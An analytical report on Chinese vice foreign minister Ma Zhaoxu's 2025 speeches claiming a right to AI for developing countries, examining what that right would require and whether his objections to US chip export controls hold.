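# Ma Zhaoxu on developing countries' right to AI and on technology restrictions

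## Who is Ma Zhaoxu, and whose position does he state?

Ma Zhaoxu is a Chinese diplomat who has been executive vice minister of foreign affairs since January 2023. In 2025 he gave four speeches on artificial intelligence (AI), two in China and two at the United Nations in New York. He said that every country has a right to develop AI and an equal claim to its benefits, and he objected to the barriers that governments put around technology in the name of national security. American and Chinese companies make the most capable AI models, the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and most developing countries have few such chips and no leading models of their own. China considers itself a developing country and part of the Global South, which is what its diplomats call the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific as a political group.

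Ma comes from Harbin, in north-east China, and studied international relations at Peking University. In 1986 he won the best-debater prize at a contest in Singapore for Asian college students, and a year later he joined the foreign ministry. He served at the embassies in London and Brussels, ran the policy planning department, and became the ministry's chief spokesman in January 2009. He became ambassador to Australia in August 2013, China's envoy to the UN in Geneva in April 2016, and its envoy to the UN in New York in January 2018. In July 2019 he returned to Beijing as a vice minister.

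As executive vice minister, Ma runs the ministry's day-to-day business under the minister, currently Wang Yi, and holds the rank of a full minister. (The ministry's English texts call him "vice" or "deputy" foreign minister, which is the same job.) He more likely speaks for China on AI because of the portfolio he took on in 2019 than because of the post itself, and he had also worked at the UN before. The portfolio covered international organisations and conferences, international economic affairs, and arms control. At the UN, AI falls under all three, because it comes up in General Assembly resolutions, development aid and the Security Council.

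The four speeches of 2025 were these:

- May 12, Tsinghua University, Beijing: the opening of the second Workshop on AI Capacity Building, a week of training for foreign officials. The audience, according to Zhao (2025), in *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*, was 37 representatives of 35 developing countries. Zambia's ambassador to the UN spoke too, and a UN under-secretary-general sent a video address, as Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held* records.
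- July 26, Shanghai: the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, before Chinese officials and foreign guests. The date comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025).
- September 24, New York: a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on AI and international peace and security, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) summarises.
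- September 25, New York: the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that the General Assembly had created the month before. The text is Ma's *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025).

### The two initiatives behind the speeches

Early in each speech Ma credits President Xi Jinping with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It is a statement of principles, with no treaty or budget. Ma describes it most fully in his Tsinghua speech, *Developing AI for Good and for All* (2025). By his account, its principles are that AI should serve people's well-being, that developers should build systems others can monitor and trace, and that laws should keep the technology under human control. It also calls for developing countries to have a larger say, with "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for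 all countries", and for governments to settle the big questions within the UN. The *People's Daily* writer He Yin writes in *China upholds fair, inclusive AI development of world* (2025) that the initiative also calls for helping developing countries close the gap in both AI and the ability to govern it, which Ma left out of his summary.

The Global Governance Initiative has a confusingly similar name but covers the reform of world governance in general. Xi put it forward at the start of September 2025 in Tianjin, at a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a grouping that includes China, Russia, India and several Central Asian states. It has five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach, and real actions. None of them is about AI. About three weeks later, at the launch of the Global Dialogue, Ma went through the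 five in order and explained what each would mean for AI. He placed the right of all countries to develop the technology under sovereign equality, and his warning against "the overstretching of the national security concept" under the rule of law.

When Ma spoke at Tsinghua in May, before the Global Governance Initiative existed, he was already asking for a fair and non-discriminatory environment, more help for developing countries and common standards under the UN. He later used the initiative more to organize these demands than to add to them. It also tied the AI message to a general Chinese case about how states should treat one another, which is probably why he adopted it so quickly.

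### How much of the message is Ma's own?

Judging by the wording, very little of the position seems to be Ma's own. The sharpest line of his Tsinghua speech is that AI is "not a game reserved for the wealthy nations or the rich people". Xi had said nearly the same at the G20 summit in November 2024, as He Yin reported in an article dated the same day as Ma's speech. In Shanghai, Ma relied even more directly on what a superior had said. Premier Li Qiang opened the meeting in the morning and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body. That afternoon, Ma spent most of his speech at the High-Level Meeting, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), explaining the purpose of that proposal.

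Some of Ma's language is older than the initiative he credits. On July 18, 2023, three months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, Ma's successor as ambassador in New York, Zhang Jun, addressed the Security Council on AI. Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, asked for equal access to AI for developing countries and a greater share in decisions about it. He also called for "an open, inclusive, just, and non-discriminatory environment for scientific and technological development". The ministry's summary of Ma's remarks to the Council twenty-six months later repeats that phrase word for word. Both men seem to have used stock ministry phrases, and perhaps the drafters of Xi's initiative did too. Between the two speeches, Wang Yi raised the subject at a 2024 UN meeting on AI capacity building; the newsletter Geopolitechs published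 the transcript.

The plainest difference between Ma and Zhang is that Ma was less direct. Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technological development for the sake of its own hegemony, and he can only have meant the United States. Ma objected to unilateralism and protectionism in the same chamber but did not say who was responsible. They also ordered their topics differently. Zhang's first two points were ethics and safety. He warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and demanded that people keep the ability to stop it at critical moments. He put fair access third, whereas Ma put it second, ahead of security. This comparison is weak evidence because it rests on a short summary of Ma's speech. But it fits his speech the next day, which opens with equality between states and contains little about the dangers of AI.

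Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, gave a version of the message in June 2026 when a reporter asked about AI. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes Mao as saying that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries" and reports that it should not slide into an arena of confrontation. Ma had said in New York that the governance of AI "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". The change from "wealthy" to "major" is awkward for Beijing. China describes itself as a developing country, so Ma's complaint does not apply to it, but Mao's does, because Ma called China "a responsible major country" in the same New York speech. Still, one translated answer at a press briefing is not enough to show a change of policy.

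Ma added two things to what Xi had already said. At Tsinghua, he presented DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap, open-source model had recently drawn worldwide attention, as a new pattern for AI development everywhere. He also based a right to AI on the sovereign equality of states. Xi's 2023 initiative already contained the idea of equal rights, and sovereign equality came first in Xi's 2025 list. Ma linked the two, though even that link may be the work of a drafter in the ministry.

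Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, has also repeated Ma's phrases. At Tsinghua Ma called AI "the crystallization of humanity's collective wisdom" and said that innovation and openness were its genes. In October 2025 Sun told officials and experts from 20 countries that AI was a crystallisation of human wisdom and should not become a privilege of the wealthy or the powerful, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Ten months later, at a UN dialogue on AI and human development in Xi'an, Sun used almost all of Ma's line, with "DNA" where the English of Ma's speech has "genes" (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026).

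Sun also asked in Xi'an for equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits for all countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) lists the same three demands in the same order when it summarizes Ma's first principle of September 25. Officials who repeat one another this closely, over three years and across several ranks, are reading from a common text. One can therefore quote Ma's speeches as the standing message of the Chinese government, but they are a poor guide to what Ma himself thinks or to any argument inside the ministry.

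### Who spoke on AI in 2026

In 2026 the ministry sent Liu Bin to the Shanghai meeting in Ma's place. Liu, an assistant minister, a grade below the vice ministers, spoke on July 18 to representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations. China does not seem to have given the subject less importance, since Xi himself opened the conference, which the premier had done the year before. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), Liu went through Xi's address under its four headings (development, security, civilisation and governance) and then invited all countries to join WAICO.

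Liu also opened the capacity-building workshop at Peking University in September, as Ma had opened the one at Tsinghua. Representatives of 37 countries attended. *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Liu told them AI would not bring shared development of its own accord and could make "the rich richer and the strong stronger". Liu also warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources. Sun had given the same warning in Xi'an a little earlier, in nearly the same words. Ma had spoken of wealthy nations at the launch of the Global Dialogue, and Sun and Liu added companies within weeks of each other.

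On October 23, 2026, Wang Yi told two Americans that China and the United States have "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI together, as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). They were John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who had come to the new city of Xiong'an for a Chinese forum on global governance. Wang also praised the Global Governance Initiative to them as an important public good, according to Xinhua's longer Russian-language report, *Глава МИД КНР призвал к совместным усилиям Китая и США* (2026). His audience probably explains why developing countries hardly figure in either report, beyond a remark that AI should be inclusive and benefit everyone.

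No speech on AI by Ma from 2026 has turned up, though a minor one could easily have been missed. On July 22 and 23, a few days after Liu spoke in Shanghai, Ma was in the United States for talks with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau. He also met Ivan Kanapathy of the National Security Council, Elbridge Colby of the Defense Department and members of both houses of Congress. China Daily's *Vice-foreign minister visits US, meets senior officials* (2026) does not mention AI. But the ministry summarized the talks in one sentence, about carrying out what the two presidents had agreed and building "strategic stability", which could cover almost any topic, including AI.

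The record of the G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on October 30 and 31 is fuller. Xinhua's correspondent 徐 (2026) reported in *二十国集团外长会未就地缘和经济安全问题达成共识* that the meeting ended without a joint communiqué. Ma talked there about security, energy and supply chains. Neither that report nor the ministry's own account, which TMTPost carried as *外交部副部长马朝旭出席二十国集团外长会*, includes any remarks by him on AI. Much of the rest resembled what he had said in New York. He criticized building walls and cutting supply chains, and he warned governments against politicizing trade, using it as a weapon or treating it as a security issue. He had made the same complaint about AI a year earlier.

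## What right to AI does he claim for developing countries?

Ma made the claim most directly on September 25, 2025, at the launch of the Global Dialogue. He said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or wealth, "have the right to AI development". In English, that could mean a right to develop AI or a right to use AI to develop a country. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the first meaning in its summary of the speech, which refers to the rights of all countries "to develop AI". Ma added that countries are entitled to take part in AI development and governance, to contribute to decisions, and to benefit from the results "on an equal footing". In other speeches, he asked for a "non-discriminatory environment" for technology.

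Ma claims four things for developing countries: freedom to develop AI, an equal part in making the rules, an equal share of the benefits, and access to technology without discrimination. He does not distinguish between them, but they would require different things of different parties.

### What each claim would require of others

Freedom to develop AI is the right that requires the least from others. Other governments would only have to avoid interfering, and nobody would have to pay for anything, teach anyone or hand anything over.

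To give developing countries an equal part in making the rules, the states that already belong to the bodies where governments discuss AI would have to admit new members or move the work to the UN, which Ma calls the "main channel". He softens the claim to an equal part almost immediately by asking for "greater representation and voice" for developing countries, which a country could get and still be far from equal. The United States had already refused the day before, when its representative told the Security Council that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a UN press release on the debate.

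The claim to an equal share of the benefits is Ma's most ambitious and his vaguest. In Shanghai he wanted all developing countries to "benefit equally from AI advancement", but he did not say equally with whom, or whether he meant profits, cheap services or better hospitals. He came closest to giving a reason at Tsinghua. The ministry's text of that speech, *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu At the Opening Ceremony* (2025), calls AI "a common asset of mankind" because it crystallises humanity's collective wisdom. He seems to mean that models learn from what people everywhere have written and discovered, so people everywhere have a claim on the benefits.

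This is a decent argument for some share, though not obviously for an equal one. It is also weakest for the people who most need it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists that the General Assembly set up, reports that people speak more than 7,000 languages and that AI development reflects only a small fraction of them. Speakers of the others have contributed the least to the common asset. Common ownership has a legal precedent in the UN's law of the sea convention, under which the minerals of the deep seabed are the common heritage of mankind and an international authority is responsible for sharing out the benefits. Ma proposed neither such an authority nor a levy for AI.

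It is also unclear who would owe the share. Ma speaks of countries throughout, but private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, by the panel's figures. If AI is a common asset, the owners of DeepSeek owe something to Zambia just as the owners of OpenAI do, though Ma did not draw that conclusion.

A rule of non-discriminatory access would bind governments that decide which foreigners may buy advanced technology, as the United States does through export controls. It would require equal treatment but would not oblige anyone to supply the technology. A company would not violate it by charging every customer the same price, even if only rich countries could afford it.

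### A right to be left alone or a right to be helped

Philosophers distinguish negative rights, which are rights not to be hindered, from positive rights, which are rights to be helped. Someone breaches a negative right by acting, such as by blocking a sale or cutting off a service. With a positive right, it is unclear who has breached it until someone settles who must help and how much.

Ma's wording mostly suggests a negative right. He uses "right" and "entitled" for developing AI, taking part and benefiting, but his language about help is weaker. At Tsinghua he said that countries "should" help developing countries build capacity, and that China would "encourage all parties" to offer finance, training, technology and joint research. In New York he said that China "supports" the Secretary-General's proposals. He didn't say how much money was needed or who would pay. The exception is the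 right to benefit "on an equal footing", because a country that starts with almost nothing could hardly reach equality without help. Taken literally, that phrase implies very large transfers, some of them from China, but nothing else in the speeches suggests that Ma meant it literally.

Suppose a country of ten million people wants a chatbot in its own language for its health clinics. It has no advanced chips, its electricity fails most weeks, and it has only a few dozen engineers who could train a model, many of whom would leave for better-paid jobs at companies abroad. A right not to be hindered would help it get chips only if a foreign government was blocking the sale, and the country would still have to pay for them. That right would not help with the power cuts or the loss of engineers, because no foreign government is causing either. A right to be helped would cover all of these problems,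 but Ma's version does not require anyone in particular to help.

The country may not need to train a model from scratch, though. In a November 2026 brief on AI capacity, the UN's scientific panel wrote that countries can also use existing systems or adapt openly available ones. They can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The clinics would still need to test the result. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, explains that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get round the safety protections more easily in some of them. To address this, the panel proposes test questions written with native speakers.

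So the country has to pay only for a cloud contract and some months of work by people who know the language, rather than for a data centre. It also needs a foreign developer willing to publish a model and a foreign company willing to rent out its machines. The right Ma claims guarantees neither, although a government that forbade the rental would presumably violate that right. Laos has done something similar. Yang (2026) reports in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* that Chinese companies helped it build a Lao language model in 2025.

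The panel calls adapting a foreign model a route to "sovereign AI", but Jiang Tianjiao, a Shanghai researcher quoted by Yang, warns of a future in which advanced economies control the underlying models and developing countries only fine-tune them. Jiang calls this a hierarchy that looks like a division of work. By that standard, a country that built a clinic chatbot on DeepSeek would still depend on a foreign supplier, though a Chinese one instead of an American one. But it would have a copy of the model that the supplier could not take back, which the panel notes is an advantage of open models.

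### How wide the divide is

Ma gave no figures for the AI divide at Tsinghua, in Shanghai or at the launch of the Global Dialogue. The panel's report of July 2026 has these for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The rest of the world includes Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe, so developing countries other than China have only part of that 10%. The exact shares are uncertain because the count covers only clusters known to outsiders. Even so, China has far less computing power than the United States, but it has more than the rest of the world combined and produced more than twice as many notable models. That sets it well apart from the other countries Ma was speaking for.

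The gap in use is much narrower. From April to June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*. About two billion people, 24% of the world's population, were still offline. Yang gives the International Monetary Fund's average scores for AI readiness as 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries.

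On policy, the panel cites the UN's trade and development body as saying that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The figure of 118 comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. The report deliberately left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. People still quote the figure in 2026 as if it were current, but it measures only exclusion from those seven initiatives and is older than the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created for all its members.

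Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, gave figures for Africa in the Security Council debate of September 24, 2025, at which Ma also spoke. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript, has all of them:

- Internet coverage was 38% in Africa, against a world average above 68%. Both numbers match the estimates for 2024 of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The agency groups Algeria and its North African neighbours with the Arab states, however, so its African figure mainly describes countries south of the Sahara. The world average has also moved on, to about 76% in 2026 if 24% are offline.
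- Africa had 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data. The population share is about right. Attaf gave no source for the 1%. It is compatible with the panel's 10% for everyone outside the United States and China, but that is a weak check.
- Only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology. Attaf gave no source here either, and the number depends on which rules one considers necessary. It also concerns information technology in general, so one shouldn't quote it as a count of AI laws.

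Attaf said that Africa rejects "being transformed into a lab rat" for testing these technologies, above all military ones. Ma's list does not include this demand. In his speeches, he takes it for granted that every country wants AI, and he claims no right to refuse it. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* makes a related objection to the UN's own programme. It argues that the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable, and that its plans for building capacity could make poorer countries more reliant on the Global North's digital infrastructure. The same objection about reliance could apply to a country that builds on Chinese infrastructure.

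### Does an equal right leave room for limits?

Ma mentioned the dangers of AI, mostly in single sentences. At Tsinghua he asked for "equal emphasis to development and security" and repeated Xi's demand that AI remain under human control. He told the Security Council that there should be no lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without human intervention. In its summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept only a general "bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability". UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more specific at the same meeting and asked for a binding treaty against such weapons by 2026. When Ma announced the right to AI development a day later, the only danger he named was that AI might become "an instrument of hegemony".

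An equal right can have limits, as long as they apply to everyone. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Ma must know well from handling arms control for the ministry, recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. In return, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and international inspectors check that they comply. Ma claims a similar right for AI, and his phrase "peaceful utilization" suggests something like the treaty's condition, but he proposes no inspections. The treaty also lets five states, including China, keep their nuclear weapons. Limits on AI could similarly protect the leading countries, which should worry developing countries.

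Ma praised DeepSeek's open-source approach in the same speech in which he called for human control. The panel finds that developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can do almost nothing about misuse afterwards, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. So the openness that would help the clinics also takes away a means of control. The panel expects governments to restrict access to the most powerful models for national security reasons, but it still favours wider access to computing power. Ma might well accept limits on the most powerful models alongside help with less powerful ones, but he has not said how powerful a model must be before access is limited.

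Applying the same rules to everyone can also put poor countries at a disadvantage. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, argues in the university's *The Algorithm Divide* that strict safety regulation could shut companies from poor countries out of major markets, even if their products were safe, because they could not afford to prove it.

Governments have since tried to combine access and control. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Two months later, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley said there that every country should be able to build,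 test and use AI on its own terms. Participants urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced AI under human control and proposed regional pools of chips that countries could share. Guterres asked for independent oversight and a common framework within a year.

This is close to what Ma wants, but it adds some details he has left out. He has not said who would decide that a system is too dangerous for anyone to build, whether foreign inspectors could examine a Chinese laboratory, or whether "all countries" includes those under UN sanctions, such as North Korea.

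### States and the people who live in them

Every right on Ma's list belongs to a country. Even his "people-centered" principle, as he explained it in New York, is about enabling "all countries to share in its benefits". A government could exercise its right to develop AI by building a system to track its critics, and if another government refused to sell it the parts, the second government would seem to be in the wrong under Ma's principles.

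The General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development says that "every human person and all peoples" are entitled to participate in, contribute to and enjoy development. Ma's sentence uses nearly the same verbs in the same order, so his drafters may have adapted it from the declaration, replacing persons and peoples with countries.

China replies that its position already covers individuals. Ma told the Security Council that AI should serve human well-being "on the premise of respecting human dignity, rights and interests", and at Tsinghua he asked for services that small businesses and the general public could easily use. China also appeals to sovereignty. In Shanghai, Ma promised to build common rules while "fully respecting diversified policies and practices of countries". Alex Gakuru, who directs a technology law centre in Kenya, argues for this more warmly than Ma does.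 Yang, writing for the state-run China Daily, quotes Gakuru's praise for the Lao language model, which the Lao government had a role in and which Gakuru believes protects the country's language and culture.

This argument has some merit, because a single farmer cannot commission a language model and speakers of a small language will often need their state to act for them. The panel also warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Spreading the technology might reduce that danger between countries, but it would do little to protect people from their own government. Ma mentions dignity and rights, but he leaves each government to decide what these require and names no court or UN body to which a citizen could complain.

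## What does he object to in technology restrictions, and does the objection hold?

Ma made his fullest complaint about technology restrictions at the Security Council on September 24, 2025. He rejected decoupling (cutting economic ties with a rival), breaking supply chains, and overstretching the idea of national security. In the UN's machine-generated transcript, he also objected to "erecting high fences around a small yard". The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has none of these phrases, only a general call to "resolutely oppose unilateralism and protectionism".

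In his four speeches in 2025, Ma never names the United States or mentions export controls. But "small yard, high fence" is an American term for US controls, so most people in the chamber must have known which country he meant.

Ma was speaking for developing countries, but the American controls are aimed mainly at China, so his argument also needs the claim that restrictions on China hurt other developing countries. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, had made that claim nine months earlier. Minlu Zhang (2024) reported in *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide* that Fu told the Council that "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" undermine all countries' right to use new technology, particularly that of developing countries.

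### What Americans meant by the phrase

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, the researchers Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks used "small yard, high fence" to advise protecting a few critical technologies strictly and leaving other trade with China alone. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the phrase famous. Sullivan (2023), *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, uses it to describe "carefully tailored restrictions" on the most advanced semiconductors. Sullivan denied that these were a "technology blockade", as Beijing called them, and said they were "not targeting emerging economies" but concerned a narrow slice of technology and a few countries "intent on challenging us militarily".

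Ma's list does not distinguish the small yard from decoupling, but Sullivan presented the small yard as an alternative to decoupling, which he rejected in the same speech. Some Americans thought the small yard too weak because it stopped short of decoupling. Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass argued in a collection of responses published by Brookings that the United States did need to decouple.

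The Chinese objection makes more sense if the restrictions didn't stay narrow. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first big set of chip controls, Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. That is a much wider aim than denying an opponent particular weapons, and it has no obvious stopping point.

### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It has changed them often, and not always in the same direction:

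- October 2022: The bureau required licences for selling the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China.
- October 2023: It closed gaps in those rules. It also extended the controls on chipmaking machines to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From that November, sellers also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China.
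- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the whole world into tiers. About 20 close allies could buy almost freely. Some 120 countries faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The remaining countries, China and Russia among them, could buy practically none.
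- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the tiers, two days before companies had to comply.
- January 2026: The bureau eased its policy on sales to China. It would now judge applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, where before it had presumed a refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include outside testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough chips.
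- November 2026: A new rule restricted the remote use of chips by Chinese companies and added licence requirements for five more countries.

The November rule addresses a gap in the earlier ones, under which a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and precision. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small number for a data centre.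 Operators who already provide more than that have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on to forbidden users. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status in the control system. The rule also formally deletes most of the January 2025 rule, which the bureau had never enforced.

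### The American case

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke for the United States directly after Ma. He rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies and, according to the United Nations press release, warned that broad overregulation would increase the danger of the technology serving "tyranny and conquest". He also offered American AI exports to partner countries. Two months earlier, Trump had ordered a programme to sell them complete packages of American chips, models and software. The offer was a direct answer to the charge of exclusion, since developing countries could have the technology if they bought it from the United States on American terms.

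The bureau gives military reasons for the controls, arguing that large amounts of computing power can train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, run cyberattacks and spread disinformation. A data centre's owner usually can't see what a customer is training, and the same chips can train a translation system or a tool for breaking into power grids. This is a serious argument for controlling the chips as well as their uses. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what shoppers and social media users see next, which is some evidence that the bureau tried to avoid restricting ordinary business.

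The other reason for the restrictions is to keep the United States ahead in AI. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) describes the ban on selling China the most advanced chips as an attempt to "maintain an edge" in the AI rivalry. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster likewise say the long-term aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for both military and civilian purposes.

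American officials can reply that a lead in general-purpose AI is a military lead, because the same models have civilian and military uses. They may be right. But if they are, national security covers most of advanced AI, and the phrase "small yard" fits poorly. Ma's charge of overstretching therefore has some force, though he offers no test for telling security measures from protectionism. No court has settled the question either. In December 2022, China complained to the World Trade Organization about the first controls, and Washington answered that the organization had no authority to judge national security matters.

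The easing of January 2026 may have happened because the H200 had aged and selling it no longer gave up much of an advantage. Or the controls may always have been partly leverage in trade talks, which is closer to what Beijing suspects.

### Do controls on China hurt other countries?

The effect on a developing country depends a great deal on which country it is. For the advanced chips that the rules cover, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

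| Who wants to buy the chips | Is a US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company in any country | Yes |
| A Lao company in Laos | Yes |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since November 19, 2026 |
| An American company in Malaysia | No, provided the exporter reports the sale |
| A Zambian company in Zambia | No, unless its data centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold |

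Laos needs licences because it is in one of the groups of countries that the bureau treats as security risks. Pakistan, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are in such groups too. These cases count against Sullivan's assurance about emerging economies. But most African countries are in Zambia's position, and the law on chips is hardly a barrier for them.

The January 2025 tiers would have made Ma's case much stronger, because they capped sales to most of the developing world, including countries with no part in the rivalry. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the official aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accepted security conditions. Even so, a cap of 50,000 chips would have affected countries with large ambitions, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states,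 but not a country that could afford only 500. Washington announced the withdrawal of the tiers on May 13, 2025, the day after Ma's speech at Tsinghua, so he had lost his best example by the time he spoke in New York.

Fourteen months later the November rule gave him a new one, and Malaysia is the clearest case. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly US$100 billion of investment in the country's data centres since 2021, and analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would have to notify 117 approved projects of the requirements. Companies asked for clearer guidance and more support, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

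Some of this business probably exists because of the earlier controls, which gave Chinese companies that could not import chips a reason to rent them in nearby countries. Tang reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The new rule removes part of an advantage that the earlier controls created. The investors' losses could still be real, but it would be wrong to count them all as harm to an uninvolved developing country.

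The exemption for American companies is harder to defend. A Malaysian company that wants to run its own AI data centre in Johor now has to wait for a decision in Washington, while an American competitor there does not. Malaysians can still rent computing power from the American company, so they keep much of their access to it but lose some of the chance to own the machines. In Ma's terms this is plain discrimination, and it restricts the freedom to develop AI more than the freedom to use it. The bureau would say that American companies are easier to supervise. The exemption also suits its stated wish to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

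Neither Malaysia nor Singapore used Ma's language in its response. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His government told data centres to comply and began looking into the alleged re-exports. Singapore said it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get round other countries' laws, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. Both governments have a lot of American investment to protect, so their restraint doesn't prove they think the rule is fair.

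A country that cannot get American chips might turn to China's, but American law also applies to those. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the bureau warned on the day it withdrew the tiers that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment. The bureau reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without permission. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's processors, and her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. Of all the American measures, this warning fits Ma's description best, because it discourages a third country from buying a product that China is willing to sell.

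### Prices and free models

For the poorest countries, the price of chips matters more than export licences. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2024, so a modest cluster of 1,000 would have cost about $30 million before the building and electricity. Removing every American control would not lower that cost much. It might even make things slightly worse for these countries, because each chip that a Chinese company can't buy is available to another buyer, and chips have been scarce enough for Washington to demand proof of adequate American supply before it allows any exports to China. This is only an inference from supply and demand, and the effect may be tiny.

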